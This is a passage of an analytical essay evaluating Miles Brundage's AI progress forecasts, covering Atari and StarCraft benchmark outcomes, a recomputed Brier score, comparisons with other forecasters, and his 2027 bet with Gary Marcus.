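| Median, no-op starts | 223% | 434% |
| Median, human starts | 153% | 358% |
| Frames of play per game | 200 million | 22.8 billion |
| Hardware per game | 1 GPU | 1 GPU and 376 CPU cores |
| Training time per game | 10 days | 5 days |

The console runs at 60 frames per second, so Rainbow trained on the equivalent of about 39 days of continuous play per game and Ape-X on about 12 years.

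Bellemare told Brundage that Ape-X had the best results available but used far more computing power than earlier agents. Comparing them was therefore "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than measuring progress in the technology. Bellemare believed the forecasts for the median and the mean would all be false if the agents were compared at equal computing power.

Bellemare also saw a case for crediting methods that work on large distributed systems, and there is evidence for this. Horgan and colleagues reported that Gorila, an earlier DeepMind system, used more than 100 CPUs but reached a median of only 96% on 49 games, so plentiful hardware did not guarantee a high score. But they also found that Ape-X's scores improved steadily as the number of players rose from 8 to 256, even though the learner made the same number of updates. Ape-X needed both a design that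 could use hundreds of processors and a laboratory that could supply them. It set a new state of the art for laboratories with that much hardware, while Rainbow's 223% remained the best comparable result Brundage knew of with the resources typical of 2016.

Brundage's 2016 paper had asked people to state resources such as hardware and data, but the median and mean forecasts set no limit on either. If Brundage had specified one GPU and 200 million frames, both median forecasts would have been clearly false. The 2017 forecasts also left out the condition about no-op starts. With human starts, Ape-X's median was 358%, which makes the 300–500% forecast true and the 400–500% forecast false.

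Brundage's rulings were not entirely consistent about resources either. He excluded UNREAL because of its tuning but accepted Ape-X, which used 114 times as many frames as Rainbow. But the review quotes Bellemare's objection and gives Rainbow's score, so readers can apply the stricter rule themselves.

### The other benchmark forecasts

The forecast for the mean started from 877%, the score in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016). To reach the forecast range of 1,500–4,000%, the mean had to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6 in a year. Brundage judged the forecast correct based on agents trained on 300 million frames per game, compared with the more typical 100 or 200 million.

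At 200 million frames, Rainbow's mean is about 1,465%, calculated from the scores that Gruslys and colleagues list. This is just below the range, so it narrowly supports Bellemare. Video Pinball alone contributes 644 percentage points. If random play earned nothing at Video Pinball and all the other numbers stayed the same, Rainbow's mean would be 874%. Because one game affects the mean so much, the forecast was a poor test of whether Brundage could predict general progress.

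The forecast about learning from less data was the only one of the six to include a resource limit. Brundage started from UNREAL's roughly tenfold improvement over A3C and predicted that this improvement would double. But Jaderberg and colleagues had measured it on Labyrinth, so it was uncertain evidence about Atari.

Rainbow appeared to meet the target, though Bellemare could not find a published figure for the number of frames A3C used to reach its Atari score. Bellemare first assumed 320 million, in which case Rainbow would have needed 7–8% as many frames and the forecast would have been false. A3C's speed and four days of training then suggested about 1 billion, which put the 5% target at 50 million frames. Hessel and colleagues found that Rainbow passed the final scores of all the earlier agents they compared, including A3C, within 44 million frames. The ruling is therefore reasonable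 if the estimate of 1 billion is roughly right.

The forecast for Montezuma's Revenge was the clear failure. Players must perform a long sequence of actions before they earn any points, so an agent that learns by trying random moves rarely finds a reward. A score of 120% requires about 5,700 points. Gruslys and colleagues list 384 for Rainbow and 2,643.5 for the best version of their own agent, Reactor. Bellemare had co-written a 2016 paper in which one run scored well over 120%, but other runs did not reproduce the result. Brundage had not specified whether the best run or the average would count, and ruled the forecast false because researchers usually report averages. He had relied on a few optimistic experts for this forecast instead of extending a trend line.

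On Labyrinth, UNREAL's mean score across 13 levels was 87% and its median was 92%. In 2017, DeepMind researchers combined it with population-based training, which trains many agents at once and repeatedly replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. Their paper included two extra levels, which Brundage removed before calculating a mean of 165% and a median of 133.5%. Population-based training adjusts hyperparameters during training, but UNREAL's original scores had also come from a search over 50 settings, so tuning makes this comparison less unfair than it would on Atari.

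### After 2017

OpenAI researchers passed the human tester's average on Montezuma's Revenge in October 2018, with an agent that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games. Grace compared this with a 2016 survey whose median estimate was a 10% chance that AI could beat professional testers on all Atari games by 2021, and a 50% chance by 2026. Only about 20 researchers answered each version of the question, but they seem to have underestimated progress on the full set of games. Brundage had overestimated progress on the hardest game.

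The median doesn't show this difference. Ape-X reached a median of 434% while Montezuma's Revenge remained unsolved, because a median depends only on the games in the middle. Gruslys and colleagues point out that scoring 0 or 2,500 points at Montezuma's Revenge would affect the median equally, since both scores are below the human level. They also ranked the agents on each game and averaged the ranks, which gives every game equal weight. A trend line for the median can therefore predict typical scores well but give little indication of when agents will solve the hardest games.

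The human baseline also seems low. Grace easily found higher scores online for a few of the games, though those players may have had more time per game than the tester.

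## Forecasts from judgement and the score for 2017

### Tweets from 2013 to 2016

Most of Brundage's early forecasts were passing remarks on Twitter, and few were based on a graph. In January 2017 he reviewed them by downloading all his tweets, searching for strings such as "predict", "expect" and "SOTA" (state of the art), and annotating the results, leaving out the vaguest. He found many more forecasts than he remembered making.

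Most of Brundage's forecasts from judgement lack a probability, a date or a test of whether they came true, so nobody can score them. In June 2013, he expected three teams to "do well" in the first round of a robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition came first out of 28, a NASA-related team came fifth, and Carnegie Mellon's team apparently finished outside the top six. Brundage counted this as two out of three, but "do well" could mean the top three or the top half. He had also been an intern at the winning institute and had seen how much effort it was putting into the contest.

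On 1 January 2015, Brundage tweeted that he expected DeepMind to demonstrate "some sort of mind blowing learning thing" that year, probably in a three-dimensional world. He added that 2016 would not surprise him, but that anything later would mean his model was very wrong. DeepMind's A3C algorithm produced impressive early results in Labyrinth in early 2016. In another tweet that day, he guessed that by 2016 DeepMind would have mastered many hard video games from around 2000. That forecast was wrong, as DeepMind kept working on Atari games and built new environments of its own.

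The tweet with the longest horizon dates from 8 January 2016. Brundage had previously thought massive progress within about ten years was implausible, but wrote that it "now seems plausible enough to plan for". He also expected it to become clearer that "human-level AI" is a problematic threshold, one that AI would have passed long before in many domains.

The ten years ended in January 2026, and the progress was massive by any ordinary standard. When Brundage wrote the tweet, researchers were still testing their best agents on Atari games. By the end of 2025, AI systems scored 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In February 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take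 people more than eight hours. The remark about human-level AI also looks right, since AI is far above people at Go and below them at other things. But the main tweet gave no probability, and planning for massive progress could have been sensible even if none had come, so the tweet was good advice more than a successful forecast.

### The 2017 forecasts without a trend line

Brundage put his forecasts for 2017 in one blog post and gave each a confidence level. Besides those about Atari and Labyrinth, five were due by the end of the year.

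The first forecast was about transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another. Brundage was 70% confident that something "really impressive" would happen. Sufficient evidence included a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, a keynote at a major conference, wide coverage in the technology press, or the agreement of seven out of ten experts chosen by somebody else. A year later he consulted Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in the field. Ruder saw significant progress but doubted that experts would agree on a particular achievement, and suggested ruling the forecast false. Brundage did so, relying on Ruder's guess about other experts instead of polling ten of them.

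Brundage was 60% confident that speech recognition would be "essentially solved", with better-than-human results on about seven of ten benchmarks suggested by experts. He ruled this false without consulting experts, because no leading laboratory had made such a claim and systems still struggled with noise, accents and several people talking at once. The ruling is probably right, but Brundage did not apply the test he had set. Nobody compiled the list of ten benchmarks, and his standard was stricter than the original, since a system can beat people on most recognized benchmarks and still fail in a noisy room.

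Brundage also gave a 60% chance that one of the top three programs in the annual tournament for the strategy game StarCraft would use deep learning (neural networks with many layers). None of the top three did, though the fourth-placed program did. He ruled the forecast false because he treated the tournament result as a necessary condition. A more generous judge could have called it true, since its heading was "StarCraft progress via deep learning" and researchers had made progress on parts of the game.

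The other two forecasts were safer. Brundage was 90% confident that no human would win a five-game match against a program very similar to the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, on similar hardware. Ke Jie, a leading Chinese player, lost 3–0 to such a program in 2017, though the forecast would have come true even if nobody had played. Brundage was 95% confident that nobody would build broadly human-level AI by the end of the year, and later called this forecast a "freebie".

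### Recomputing the Brier score

Brundage graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A 70% forecast adds 0.09 to the sum if it comes true and 0.49 if it fails. If an event's real chance is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the score worse on average.

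| Forecast | Confidence | Outcome | Ruled by | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True | Brundage, Bellemare | 0.0400 |
| Median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True | Brundage, Bellemare | 0.1600 |
| Mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | Brundage, Bellemare | 0.1600 |
| A3C's Atari score from 5% of the data | 70% | True | Brundage, Bellemare | 0.0900 |
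| Montezuma's Revenge above 120% | 70% | False | Brundage, Bellemare | 0.4900 |
| Labyrinth above 120% | 60% | True | Brundage | 0.1600 |
| Impressive transfer learning | 70% | False | Brundage, advised by Ruder | 0.4900 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | Brundage | 0.3600 |
| Deep learning in StarCraft's top three | 60% | False | Brundage | 0.3600 |
| AlphaGo unbeaten | 90% | True | Brundage | 0.0100 |
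| No human-level AI | 95% | True | Brundage | 0.0025 |
| **Total** | | **7 of 11 true** | | **2.3225** |

Dividing 2.3225 by 11 gives 0.21. Brundage published 0.22 because his calculation has a twelfth term. This term comes from a 60% forecast that either of two techniques from 2016 would help produce the impressive transfer learning. He wrote that this forecast should not count, since no such result appeared, but he mistakenly left it in the formula as a failure, which made his score slightly worse.

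Brundage described his score of 0.22 as slightly better than chance, taking chance to be 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Someone who picked probabilities at random would average 0.33, as Levermore (2023) notes in a study of other AI forecasts. A forecaster who knew in advance that seven of the eleven forecasts would come true, and gave each a 64% chance, would score 0.23. Brundage did a little better than this, but only because of the two safe forecasts, on AlphaGo and human-level AI. Without them, his score is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

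A score near 0.25 is still consistent with fairly accurate probabilities, because most of Brundage's forecasts were at 60% or 70%, and such forecasts score poorly even when the confidence is exactly right. If all eleven probabilities had been right, the expected score would have been 0.19, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 assuming independent outcomes. His average confidence was 70%, and 64% of the forecasts came true. Three of the five forecasts at 60% succeeded, as did one of the three at 70% and all three at 80% or more. His calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share that came true, was therefore reasonable overall, though the groups are tiny.

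Brundage also concluded that forecasts from quantitative trends did better than those from expert opinion, gut feeling or the popularity of a field. The scores support this if the median and mean forecasts count as correct, since the four forecasts that used plotted Atari data then score 0.11 and the other seven score 0.27. If Bellemare's objection about computing power makes the median and mean forecasts false, the four trend-based forecasts score 0.36, worse than the other seven, and the overall score rises to 0.30. The advantage of the other seven again depends on the two safe forecasts, without which they score 0.37. Brundage's trend lines predicted record scores well when laboratories could spend as much as they liked, but this doesn't show that he could predict progress at a fixed level of resources.

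### The StarCraft forecast for 2018

Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, so this forecast was still open when he calculated the score. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional known as TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and another, MaNa, 5–0 on 19 December.

TLO normally played Zerg, one of the game's three races, but had to play Protoss, and he described his level with it as "not pro level", according to Synced (2019). MaNa specialized in Protoss and ranked higher, so the second match is better evidence. DeepMind kept both matches secret until 24 January 2019, when DeepMind (2019) presented AlphaStar as the first AI to defeat a top professional. On 1 January 2019, anyone relying on public information would have judged the forecast false.

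Players and other observers argued about whether the matches had been fair. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, compared how fast AlphaStar and professionals gave commands. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute over one game, and MaNa averaged 270. But many of MaNa's fastest bursts were unimportant key presses early in the game, while AlphaStar's came in battle, where precise control of each unit can decide the result. Professionals usually peaked at 200–350 actions a minute in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case of one exceeding about 450. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar's peak over five seconds was close to or above 500.

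AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from every player, while humans have to move a camera around. MaNa beat a version with a camera restriction in a live game in January, though that version had only half as much training. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the earlier match.

The forecast should still count as true, because Brundage asked only whether an AI would beat a professional. He had admitted that he did not know the best way to measure this. A 2016 survey of AI researchers included a stricter milestone, for a StarCraft program that sees only a video of the screen, and Levermore still marked it as unmet in 2023.

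The ruling does not affect the score, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 whether it succeeds or fails. Including it leaves the average at 0.21. The ruling may have mattered more to a bet Brundage made on the forecast, which he mentioned in the 2018 review without giving the terms. If they required public evidence by the deadline, the result of the bet could have depended on DeepMind's secrecy.

### What Brundage learned from the misses

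All four failed forecasts overestimated progress. Brundage took this as a reason to adjust his expectations somewhat, but pointed out that some questions could not have produced the opposite error. The Montezuma's Revenge forecast, for example, had a minimum score and no maximum, so a score far higher than he expected would still have made it true.

This objection applies to all four failures. Seven of the eleven forecasts could fail only if AI did worse than Brundage expected, so the direction of the errors shows little, but their number is informative. His probabilities for those seven implied that about 4.8 would come true, and three did. If the probabilities had been right and the outcomes independent, three or fewer would have come true about 14% of the time. That is some evidence that he was too optimistic, but it is far from conclusive.

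Brundage also argued that underestimating AI is more dangerous than overestimating it, because most sensible responses to rapid progress, such as more safety research, are worthwhile anyway. He therefore preferred to err slightly on the high side. But the danger of underestimating AI is a reason to prepare for unlikely events, and that doesn't require giving them higher probabilities, since a government can plan for something it thinks has only a 30% chance of happening.

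Brundage thought he had trusted a few bullish experts too much in his forecasts on speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge. He spent much of his time with people who worried about AI's effects on society, some of them because they expected fast progress, so the views he heard were a skewed sample. He resolved to seek out more skeptics.

He found that he had done better in fields he knew well, such as Atari, than in unfamiliar ones, such as speech recognition. But the effect of familiarity is hard to separate from that of having data, since he had also plotted trends for Atari. His one miss on Atari was the forecast that relied on experts. The popularity of transfer learning had also misled him. Researchers may crowd into a field because its problems are difficult and interesting, so a field's popularity is not evidence that its problems will be solved soon.

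### Comparison with other forecasters

Brundage noted that a score is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable AI is, or how other people would have answered the same questions. Levermore offers the closest comparison, a score for the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which asked when 32 specific tasks would become feasible. Levermore gave the median answers a Brier score of 0.21, based on about five and a half years of forecasts that could by then be checked.

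The researchers' score of 0.21 happens to match Brundage's corrected score, but the questions and time spans were different. Levermore judged that ten milestones had happened, while the researchers' answers implied about nine. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened, would also have scored 0.21. Like Brundage, the researchers did little better than someone who knew only the overall success rate, although Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which probably made their score worse.

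The researchers' timing was good, however. Levermore recalculated their score with every expected time multiplied by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.27, and then divided by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.29. The median answer on speech gave even odds that AI would transcribe as well as humans within ten years, by 2026. Levermore counted this as achieved by early 2023, somewhat sooner than the researchers had expected. Brundage had expected something similar to happen in 2017, which was several years too early.

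Todd reviewed recent forecasts covering about 18 months and found that most had made the opposite mistake to Brundage's and underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it passed that score a year early and reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

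But some forecasts have overestimated progress. Forecasters expected scores near 90% in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but the best results were closer to 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's on quantitative measures, and later revised this to about 75%.

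Performance in real work may lag further behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations overstated the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by factors of 33 and 41. Todd's examples come largely from benchmarks, so both findings can be right. But anyone who had corrected benchmark forecasts for Brundage's optimism in 2017 would have been badly wrong by 2026.

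### The bet with Gary Marcus

Brundage did not become more cautious. On 30 December 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI, he made a bet with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent skeptic of generative AI. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies, and learning a new video game within hours. Two require expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. The last four are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage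 needs AI to succeed at eight of the ten, so even if it manages the first six, it must also manage two of the last four.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At these 10:1 odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 10/11, or about 91%. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, each would need about an 89% chance of being achieved. In practice, a general advance would help with many of them at once.

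Less is at stake than the amounts suggest, because both men have pledged to donate them whoever wins. The result determines only who chooses the charities. Still, Marcus and Brundage write that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence. Treating the bet as a 91% forecast and adding it to the eleven from 2017 would lower his Brier score to 0.19 if he wins and raise it to 0.26 if he loses.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning when 54 people had answered the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this correct, though it allows that AI could perhaps pass the reading test. Brundage's own forecast was that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would arrive in 2025, which the same review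 rates as "likely false".

In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that "approximately zero" of the tasks had been solved so far. Marcus has an interest in the result, though. He had also dismissed a 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy", while Todd credits that forecast with anticipating AI's progress in mathematics. The terms are also more generous than a count of finished products, because a task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a system for it. A panel of judges will decide, possibly months after the deadline.
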